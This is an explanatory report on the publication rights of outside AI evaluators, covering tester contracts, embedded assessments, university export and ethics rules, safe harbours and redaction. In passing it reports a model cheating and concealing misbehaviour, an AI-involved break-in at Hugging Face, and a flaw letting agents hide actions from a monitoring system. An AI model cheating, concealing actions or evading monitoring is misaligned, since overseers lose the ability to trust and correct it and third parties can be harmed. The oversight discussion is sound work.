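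UKRI's open-access policy requires researchers to make peer-reviewed articles from its grants free to read as soon as they are published. The policy applies to articles that researchers have decided to publish, and does not require them to release every test question or transcript. The individual grant agreement determines whether the institute may see a draft early or ask for a delay, so a researcher should check it for notice periods and confidentiality terms before starting any dangerous-capability evaluation.

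### The invented intrusion test

Suppose a RAND team runs the invented test, in which an unreleased model completes a simulated intrusion in 4 of 10 runs. A defence office might pay for the work under a contract that includes the disclosure clause, or a philanthropic foundation might pay and ask only for an acknowledgement. In either case, the team must also keep any promises it made to the developer.

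| Part | Defence contract | Philanthropic grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusion | Publish if the sponsor and reviewers approve | Publish |
| Score | The sponsor could restrict it as a commercial test result | Publish with the number of runs |
| Model's name | The sponsor could restrict it for the same reason | Publish if the developer's terms allow |
| Method | Publish an outline if approved | Publish |
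| Test items | Probably keep in a restricted annex | RAND decides, and would probably withhold some |
| Elicitation technique | Probably keep in a restricted annex | RAND decides according to the danger |
| Transcripts | Share with the sponsor and readers it approves | Share with the developer, and perhaps publish extracts |

The defence-funded team would have to plan early. If it waits for the contracting officer's approval before its sponsor submits the technical paper for review, the two minimum notice periods add up to 25 working days, or five weeks. A full pre-deployment evaluation may last only several weeks, so the developer could easily release the model before the public learns the result. The sponsor would know the result in time to warn other agencies.

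Suppose the reviewers then clear the paper only if the team deletes "in 10 runs", because they think the length of the test reveals something about a military network. Saying that the model succeeded four times would be almost useless without the number of attempts. The team could suggest "in fewer than half of its attempts" instead. If the reviewers refused that too, the team would do better to leave out the number of successes than to print it alone.

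The foundation-funded team could publish once RAND had finished its own review and the developer's terms allowed it. If that team published first, the defence-funded team could repeat the result without approval, because the disclosure clause exempts information that is already public. The defence-funded team would still need approval to reveal that it had obtained the same result itself, even though that confirmation might be the most useful thing it could add.

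## What can outside testers publish about a company's models?

Anyone can test a public AI model and write about the results, within the developer's terms of use. But testers who want access to an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or the company's internal records must sign an agreement that usually gives the developer some control over what they publish. A defence office has similar control over the studies it pays for, but an AI developer is also the subject of the report, so it has a commercial reason to dislike a bad result.

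### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published three "illustrative excerpts" from its agreements with outside testers: a publication clause, a definition of confidential information and a list of exceptions. The excerpts may come from different agreements, since the first two call the tester a "Supplier" while the list of exceptions refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party". A tester who has signed the publication clause therefore can't assume that the fairly generous exceptions also apply.

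The publication clause lets testers use their results for non-commercial research and education on two conditions. They must not disclose confidential information without advance written permission, and they must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, even a report that contains no confidential information. The published wording sets no criteria for refusing approval and no deadline for a reply, much like the disclosure clause in US defence contracts.

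The agreement defines confidential information broadly, covering whatever the tester learns about OpenAI's business, customers, products and technology, as well as the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself. A tester may therefore need permission just to tell readers how much control OpenAI had over the report. The definition excludes information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that the tester got from somebody entitled to share it.

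The list of exceptions ends the duty of confidence two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. It also lets researchers publish results from a publicly available version of a model in non-commercial work without asking first. Researchers may obey a law or court order that requires disclosure, but they must try to limit what they disclose and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the three passages has an exception for a tester who voluntarily warns a government agency, though the full agreements may contain one.

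OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. An accuracy check can catch mistakes such as a wrong version number. But whether a model can "reliably" break into a network is partly a matter of judgement, and a company with the right to approve a report could treat a disagreement about this as a factual error.

### Before a release, after it and without one

Suppose a tester working under these terms gets the result from the invented example, 4 intrusions in 10 runs. The tester's options depend on what happens to the model and which passages the contract includes.

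| The model is | Publication clause and definition | List of exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreleased | The result is confidential, and publishing it needs written permission | The same, until two years have passed |
| Released later | Publishing still needs written approval | The tester can publish without approval if the result came from the public version |
| Never released | The result stays confidential with no end date | The tester can publish after two years, unless the result is a trade secret |

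Until OpenAI releases the model, the tester can share the result with OpenAI but not with the public. OpenAI can publish the result whenever it likes, and it often summarises outside tests in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. So the first public account of the test may come from the company it was meant to check.

A model's release helps the tester because the publication clause depends on whether the model is public on the proposed publication date, rather than when it was tested. A tester could write the report in secret and, with OpenAI's approval, publish it on launch day.

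However, OpenAI's wording applies to each version of a model separately. Testers often use a version without safeguards to find out what the model can do, and that version may never become public. If it completed 4 of 10 intrusions and the public version refused every time, the tester could publish the refusals but would need permission to publish the 4 successes. Readers would then not know that anyone who got round the safeguards would have a model that is fairly capable of intrusion.

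The tester could instead run the test again on the public version. Even if the two versions were equally capable, the new score would probably differ. A model with a true success rate of 40% has a 25% chance of succeeding exactly four times in ten, though it has about a 90% chance of succeeding from two to six times.

The two-year limit matters most if OpenAI never releases the model. The model's architecture could remain a trade secret for much longer than two years, but it would be harder to argue that a score alone was a trade secret. After two years, public models would probably have overtaken the model, and the warning would be of little use.

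### METR's agreements with OpenAI

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under NDAs when it was part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. It had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and it never had access to the final version of GPT-4. Some people mistook the tests for audits, and in May 2024 METR publicly corrected them, describing the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight.

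By August 2025, METR was publishing a full report on GPT-5, with a note on its independence. Sato's list of cuts included details of an "assurance checklist", a set of questions for the developer about things METR could not test itself. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR's conclusion therefore depended partly on answers that readers could not read in full.

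That November, METR went further in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by summarizing each answer. For example, OpenAI said it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR said it had not verified the answers.

METR estimated the longest tasks that OpenAI's models might manage within six months. It assumed that OpenAI could have had similarly capable models about 60 days before release, a number it chose before OpenAI told it anything. Confidential information from OpenAI then made METR more confident in its upper bound of 20 hours. One entry described this information only as related to METR's assumptions, so readers can check the arithmetic but not the reason for the extra confidence.

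METR had very little time for this work, and a serious dispute over wording could easily have taken longer than the tests. It received an early version of the model on 4 November and learned on 12 November that a bug might have affected the version it was testing. It collected new results and sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November.

The June 2026 note on GPT-5.6 Sol was almost identical to the one from November. OpenAI had the legal right to block METR's conclusions about risk, except those that depended only on information that had become public. It seems OpenAI could have blocked at least two conclusions. METR judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It was also reassured about OpenAI's ability to detect dangerous behaviour, because the company had caught and reported incidents involving the model.

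Both these conclusions were favourable to OpenAI, so the company had little reason to block them. METR's statement that the review changed no conclusions would be stronger evidence if the main findings had been alarming. METR did report, though, that Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and it had learned some of this from incidents that OpenAI shared.

The next major report concerned the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agreed at the outset to let them outline the scope and terms of their work, and that it could redact any other non-public information.

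The investigators also negotiated with OpenAI over how to describe each redaction. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says otherwise. If the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe an important cut, the investigators could have used this statement to warn readers. The GPT-5.6 Sol note contained a similar assurance, but the investigators had made theirs part of the arrangement.

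OpenAI had more influence over the prose this time. METR had not changed the conclusions or tone of the Sol report, but Wijk and colleagues edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their substantive claims, but admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. A better contract would not have removed that worry, because OpenAI had no obligation to invite anyone.

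METR accepted much tighter terms for another project that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and they could not independently disclose that it had done so.

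The researchers had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions, so there was good reason to keep the details private until OpenAI fixed it. The reason for barring them from disclosing that passages had been redacted is less obvious, since the words "OpenAI removed a passage here" tell an attacker very little. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. METR also obtained better terms from several companies at once for its Frontier Risk Report. The companies could approve the disclosure of non-public evidence but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

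### Other testers and developers

OpenAI has named two other reports that testers published after it reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wrote one on o1, and the security company Irregular wrote one on GPT-5. Their publication shows that OpenAI approves at least some outside work, but it doesn't show what OpenAI asked the testers to change.

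For-profit testers have an additional problem with OpenAI's publication clause, because it permits only non-commercial uses of their results. A security company's report on a famous model also advertises the company, and the published wording leaves unclear whether that makes the report commercial. Such a tester would do well to ask before signing.

SecureBio's staff can use its rule against letting developers remove unfavourable results to decide which contracts to refuse, but the rule does not bind developers. If a tester with such a policy signed OpenAI's publication clause unchanged, OpenAI would still have a legal right to withhold approval.

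Payment is another way developers could influence testers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers and says it never ties payment to results, though some testers decline the money. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of leading developers, but it uses a lot of free model access. Wijk and colleagues estimated they had spent about $400,000 in credits on the Hugging Face investigation alone.

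Some developers will not name their outside testers. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) among the organisations that had tested its models. Another developer said it had worked with outside organisations but declined to identify them. Without the names, readers cannot look up a tester's record or notice when an expected report fails to appear.

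### Publication rights for embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. These "embedded evaluators" could study how a company trains and uses its models instead of only testing the finished product. They would also learn far more secrets than ordinary testers do, so their right to publish matters more.

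Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic acknowledged there were no settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

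By mid-October Anthropic had also given six METR researchers employee-level access, as described in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. One security executive quoted there doubted that six people could keep up with the volume of internal documents.

METR's November report on Anthropic shows that deep access does not guarantee a complete public report. METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It warned, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the redactions included some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. The blog post adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Readers need that analysis to judge how long the trend could last.

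OpenAI has announced more specific terms. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Publication rights differ among the four research labs.

Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

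The agreement prevents Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will have access to at least one. This is a significant gap, because internal models can do harm outside the company. The experiment that led to the Hugging Face attack used an internal model as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the invented example, Transluce could not publish "4 of 10" if OpenAI used the model only internally. It could still include the score in the unredacted findings it will give to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee could act on it.

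Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, as essential. Without that right, a clause like the one that makes OpenAI's contract terms confidential could prevent an evaluator from explaining why its report was thin.

Apollo plans two public reports. Under the disclosure terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are firmer than METR's informal understanding about GPT-5.6 Sol. However, an unfavourable finding about an internal system will usually contain some confidential information, so OpenAI could often find a legitimate reason for a cut it wanted anyway. Apollo can respond by explaining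 how the redaction affects its conclusions.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that the model in the invented example had succeeded in 9 of 10 runs the week before, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or the logs before it could publish the figure. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstood remarks, but it also gives the company some control over whether its employees' statements are published. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

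Less is public about the other two assessors' rights. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than oversight, at least for now. It also plans to publish what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

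Critics object that assessors' limited access restricts what they can publish. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, but Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

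OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. But in his post on the assessors, thezvi notes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, and suggests that this could discourage other employees from talking.

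### The burden of keeping secrets

A tester that accepts confidential information has to protect it for as long as the contract lasts. The six secrecy levels and codenames described earlier shape much of METR's daily work. METR puts the secrecy level at the front of Slack channel and document names so staff don't have to remember it. Only the researchers assigned to an unreleased model can generate or read its outputs, and they work on a private copy of METR's testing software. They use the model's codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

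METR has new staff practise answering awkward questions in a mock interview. It also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting name on the screen outside a conference room, a conversation overheard through thin walls, or a bet on a public forecasting site about something they know from work. It keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews each one.

Keeping projects separate could also help METR publish. OpenAI's list of exceptions allows disclosure of information developed independently by people without access to its secrets. If METR had such a clause, staff who had never seen the unreleased model could test the public one, and their results would be easier to defend as their own. They might waste some time repeating the work of colleagues who had seen the unreleased model.

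In August 2026 METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. The first began in March, when a researcher with no access to sensitive information ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the application, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, a password that lets software use a company's models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 in free credits that a developer had given METR.

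METR did not notice at first, partly because its normal tests also use enormous amounts of credit and produce many odd error messages. It wasn't paying for the credits, so it received no bill that could have alerted it, and it could not set a spending limit on the key. The key gave access only to public models, and METR found no sign that the attacker reached anything more sensitive.

In May, after a tip-off, METR saw attackers probing its public systems and trying to phish its staff. They seemed to want money, and perhaps access to the most advanced models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through the website where it publishes transcripts of its tests. The database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but somebody had included some sensitive model data by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers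 had probed the same part of the website, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or read any non-public data.

The transcript website was meant to let outsiders check METR's work, but it nearly exposed information that METR had promised to keep secret. METR now runs its public website separately from its internal systems, has hired a security lead, and plans to hire a full-time security engineer. A university group or small nonprofit might struggle to afford comparable protection, and developers may prefer testers who can afford it.

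METR did not name the developer whose credits the attacker had used in its account of the incidents. Before publishing the account, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response to their comments.

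## What can university researchers publish?

University researchers can publish most of what they find without asking permission. Few universities have an office that reads papers before release, and academics need publications to get jobs and promotions. Defence contractors often work from the start under a clause that forbids disclosure, and testers of unreleased models usually start under an NDA. Academics have similar duties only if they agree to them, usually in return for money, data or access.

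### Directive 189

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology for military use. A National Academy of Sciences study found that a lot of technology had leaked, but that universities and open publication had contributed little. In September 1985, the Reagan administration turned this finding into policy with the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, known as National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

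Fundamental research means basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research and industrial product development. An agency that thinks national security requires control over fundamental research it funds at a university must classify the work, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. The agency can't set its own limits on who may read the results of unclassified fundamental research.

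The directive allows restrictions that a statute provides for, which could include export control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. Agencies must also keep reviewing their existing grants for possible classification, so a project that starts open might later be classified.

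Later administrations kept the policy. In a 2010 memo reported by the Federation of American Scientists, Ashton Carter, then a senior Pentagon official, told the Department of Defense not to restrict the results of fundamental research unless they were classified. But the policy applies only to federal agencies, so it doesn't help an academic whose restrictions come from an AI company.

### How a right of approval can forfeit the exclusion

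Export rules give universities a practical reason to refuse sponsors the right to approve publications. The rules restrict sending certain technology abroad, and sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. A laboratory that works with controlled technology may therefore need a government licence before some of its foreign students can join a project.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, excludes the results of fundamental research from the export rules if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. The exclusion is in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, whose current text dates from 2016.

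A sponsor can still read a draft to check whether publication would compromise patent rights, as long as this causes only a temporary delay. It can also check that the draft doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor gave the researchers. But according to University of California guidance, research stops being "fundamental" if the sponsor's review will include deciding whether to withhold the results.

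The publication clause in OpenAI's contract extracts seems to fail this test because it requires written approval before a tester publishes anything. OpenAI also defines confidential information to include the tester's own work, whereas the permitted review covers only what the sponsor supplied. A university that signed these terms unchanged would probably lose the exclusion for that project, even if OpenAI later approved every paper.

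The loss is often temporary, because results qualify again once all the restrictions have expired or the sponsor has removed them. The researchers may not need a licence anyway, since many kinds of technology don't require one. The university's main burden is working out, before publication, whether anything in the project is controlled and who may see it.

BIS can also apply the export rules to results that researchers choose to withhold. For example, an academic might publish a paper about a model's hacking abilities but keep the working attack code private because it is dangerous. They might then need legal advice before emailing the code to a colleague abroad, even though anyone could have downloaded it had they published it.

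### What universities accept from sponsors

Stanford's policy on openness in research lets a sponsor delay a paper by up to 90 days to apply for patents or comment on the manuscript. Stanford agrees to this only if there is no reason at the start to expect that the sponsor will try to suppress the paper or impose substantive changes. The University of California's guidance also allows only a temporary delay.

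Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* guidance is more cautious about general rules. It warns that government controls on access and other contractual limits on release can endanger the exclusion, though not every review does. Researchers must have the university's specialists examine the specific terms. This seems sensible for AI contracts, where one word, such as "approve" instead of "comment", can change whether the exclusion applies.

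Universities that do classified research often keep it away from their teaching campuses. MIT does its classified research at Lincoln Laboratory, a defence-funded research centre, and the University of California is a partner in the organisations that run Los Alamos and Livermore. Stanford generally refuses research that requires secrecy. A paper's author list may therefore be a misleading guide to how freely its authors could publish, since a scientist at Lincoln Laboratory and a professor on MIT's main campus work under very different rules.

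### Terms of use and access

An academic who tests a public model still has to accept the developer's terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies and found that the terms of popular systems prohibited many of the methods researchers use to find flaws, such as bypassing safeguards. Companies could close a researcher's account or take legal action.

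"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research, but withholds most of the details to protect the researchers. It describes one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem".

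Fear of suspension affected what people published as well as what they tested. Some researchers shared findings only with close contacts because they didn't know whether they could release their prompts. Others had an incentive to study milder attacks. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and it leaves out people who were too worried to start such research, so it can't show how common the problem was.

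The company policies described in the 2024 paper are now out of date, so researchers should save a copy of the terms that apply on the day they run a test. Open-weight models are easier to study because researchers can run them on their own computers, without an account that the developer could close.

Most academics also can't test a model before its release, so their warnings come too late to affect the decision to release it. They can't switch off the safeguards with an ordinary account either, so when a model refuses to attempt an intrusion, they learn very little about whether it could carry one out.

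### Ethics boards, biology rules and conferences

US universities use institutional review boards to protect people who take part in research. A test that involves only a model and a simulated network normally doesn't need a board's approval, but an uplift study with volunteers usually does. The board can require researchers to keep participants' data confidential, which may prevent them from publishing full transcripts.

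These boards don't check for information hazards. Under the current federal rule on human subjects, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the research among its risks. A board could therefore approve a study of whether AI helps novices plan a biological attack because the volunteers would be safe, without considering how readers might use the results.

US policy on dangerous biological research mainly covers laboratory work with pathogens and toxins. A May 2024 policy required institutions to review certain experiments but only encouraged them to oversee purely computational work. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, but the office missed the deadline. Researchers should ask their funder which rules it now applies, especially if they plan to check a model's answers in a laboratory.

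AI conferences have their own requirements, which change from year to year. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires authors to complete a checklist on their code, data and safeguards against misuse, though they can answer "no" if they explain why. ICML, another large conference, asks for a statement of the work's likely effects on society. These requirements make authors think about misuse, but they come late, because many authors post a preprint online before the conference's reviewers have read the paper.

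### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies make two voluntary commitments to researchers. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue anyone who tests a system in good faith and follows the company's disclosure policy. The company would treat this testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and waive any terms of use that prohibit the testing. The second is a technical safe harbour, under which the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and offer a transparent appeal if it did.

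In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the policy, respect users' privacy and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Unlike OpenAI's publication clause, this arrangement limits how long a developer can delay publication, so the developer could not prevent it by failing to reply.

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection under the legal safe harbour would depend on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards, so criminals couldn't qualify just by claiming to be researchers. Somebody who stole data, for example, would not be protected. They also argue that the company shouldn't be the sole judge of good faith, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time.

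The technical safe harbour is harder to design, because a company has to decide whether to block an account while the suspicious activity is happening. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and give them access through the institution's keys. The institution would be responsible for any misuse. The company would no longer choose the researchers, but a university worried about this responsibility might introduce prepublication review, which it has not so far required.

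Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the proposal to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, arguing that Congress encourages protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. The Department of Justice adopted a policy in 2022 against charging good-faith security researchers under the hacking law, according to CyberScoop. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a test for biased or harmful answers may not count as security research.

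Companies have adopted only parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, though the scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) still found no major developer offering comprehensive protection.

In January, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Anthropic receives vulnerability reports through HackerOne, but a developer can use the platform without adopting the safe harbour, so researchers need to check that the developer's own policy includes it.

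### How coordinated disclosure would work

Researchers who find a software flaw usually wait to publish until the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. This practice is harder to follow for AI flaws because the same attack often works on several companies' models. If a researcher tells only one developer and publishes after that developer fixes the flaw, the others may learn about the attack at the same time as criminals do.

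*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors for a Disclosure Coordination Center. A researcher would send the center a standard report with the system's name, the time of the test, steps to reproduce the flaw and some measure of how often it occurs. The center would forward the report to developers, companies that build products on the model, and government agencies. It would also set a date for public disclosure and handle requests for more time.

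Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, built a tool that does some of this. They first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both. Many researchers didn't know the developers' reporting channels existed.

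The reporting tool FLARE-AI has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. The researcher chooses the recipients or downloads the report without sending it. By default, the tool doesn't store reports centrally, where a collection of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to the design, and several of the organisations consulted have agreed to connect to it.

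The tool leaves the reporter in control, so unlike the proposed center, it doesn't settle disputes about when to publish. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions with security researchers but haven't yet measured whether the tool leads to faster repairs. A report helps only if the developer acts on it. Companies have generally been quicker to open reporting channels than to promise protection to the people who use them.

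### An openly published study of persuasion

Academics can also work with a government institute and publish in detail. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June, tested whether AI systems could change people's minds better than skilled humans. Five of the eight authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the research, and three of those five were also at Oxford.

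The study had four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Human persuaders could win cash bonuses of up to £1,000, except for the random members of the public, whose top performers got £10.

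| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

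In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. But in a follow-up survey in September, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

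Hackenburg and colleagues named the six AI models, described the persuasion strategies they had used, and released their analysis code and enough data to reproduce the results. They withheld all but 24 of the conversation transcripts because the institute doesn't allow staff to share transcripts with third parties. The November revision gives two reasons for the policy: transcripts often contain personal data, and a developer could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect to train a more persuasive model. The data statement in an earlier version didn't mention the withheld transcripts.

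Other researchers can therefore check the main effects, but they can't recount the claims in most of the conversations, so they have to rely on the released counts to test whether the AI won by providing more information. An academic team working alone would also have had to protect participants' privacy, but it could have offered the transcripts to vetted researchers under an agreement. Here, the institute's stricter rule applied to the whole project, including the authors who worked only at universities.

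### The invented intrusion test

Suppose a university researcher tests a public model through an ordinary account, and the model completes the simulated intrusion in 4 of 10 runs. A colleague gets the same result from an unreleased model, under an NDA that contains OpenAI's publication clause and definition of confidential information.

| Part | Public access only | NDA with a right of approval |
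| --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusion | Publish | Publish only with approval |
| Score | Publish with the number of runs | Confidential while the model is unreleased, and needs approval afterwards |
| Model's name | Publish with the version and test date | Publish only with approval |
| Method | Publish | Easier to publish if the researcher developed it before the contract |
| Test items | The researcher decides, and might keep some private | The same as for the method |
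| Elicitation technique | Report it to the developers, then publish after a repair or an agreed delay | Give it to the developer and ask to publish |
| Transcripts | Publish extracts without working attack steps | Confidential, because they contain the model's outputs |

The first researcher needn't embargo the whole finding. If a special prompt got round the safeguards, the researcher could report it on 1 March and publish it on 30 May, after the usual 90 days. The researcher could publish the score sooner, if this didn't reveal the prompt. The 90 days would give the developer time to block the prompt but not to remove the model's general hacking skill, which network defenders would benefit from knowing about early. The researcher might still lose the account.

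The colleague might not be able to start. The university could refuse the NDA because it gives the developer a right of approval. If the university accepted the NDA, it would have to check whether foreign students may take part. The colleague could instead sign as a private consultant, if the university allowed it, but the work would no longer be university research.

A doctoral student has more to lose from such an agreement than a professor. Examiners have to read a thesis, and most universities eventually make it public. If the developer never approved publication, the student could finish the experiments and have nothing to submit.

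## How are reports published with parts removed?

An evaluator who can't publish a whole report can often publish most of it. One way is redaction, which means removing passages from the public version. Evaluators can also blur a figure, hide a company's name, move details into a separate document, or ask a trusted person to read the original. Readers lose something different with each method, and they can allow for the loss only if they know what kind of thing is missing.

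### What each method hides

Readers can't tell a shortened report from a complete one unless the author marks the deletions, which also shows them where text is missing and which claims depend on it. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to disclose any cuts OpenAI made to their summary about its monitoring system, so readers can't tell whether anything was removed. A deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. For example, "The model succeeded in 4 of 10 runs" is much more alarming without the next sentence, which explained that the testers had given the model hints.

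Replacing a figure with a range hides the exact value, and sometimes its significance. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but "less than two" also covers a speedup of 1.1.

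When a report gives a range instead of an exact score, the right range depends on what the reader has to decide. Suppose officials delay the release of any model that completes at least 5 of 10 simulated intrusions. If the true score is 4, "fewer than 5" shows that the model is below the threshold, while "3 to 5" is narrower but doesn't show whether the model reached it.

Anonymising a company hides who is responsible. If a report attributes each fact to "one developer", it can also hide whether two facts are about the same company. A company probably has a serious problem if its agents can get round its monitoring and have shown an inclination to do so, but if those facts are about two different companies, perhaps neither does. Consistent labels, like the colours the UK institute used for models in 2024, would show which facts belong together, but each fact attached to a label makes the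 company easier to identify. In a study of only four companies, one or two facts may be enough.

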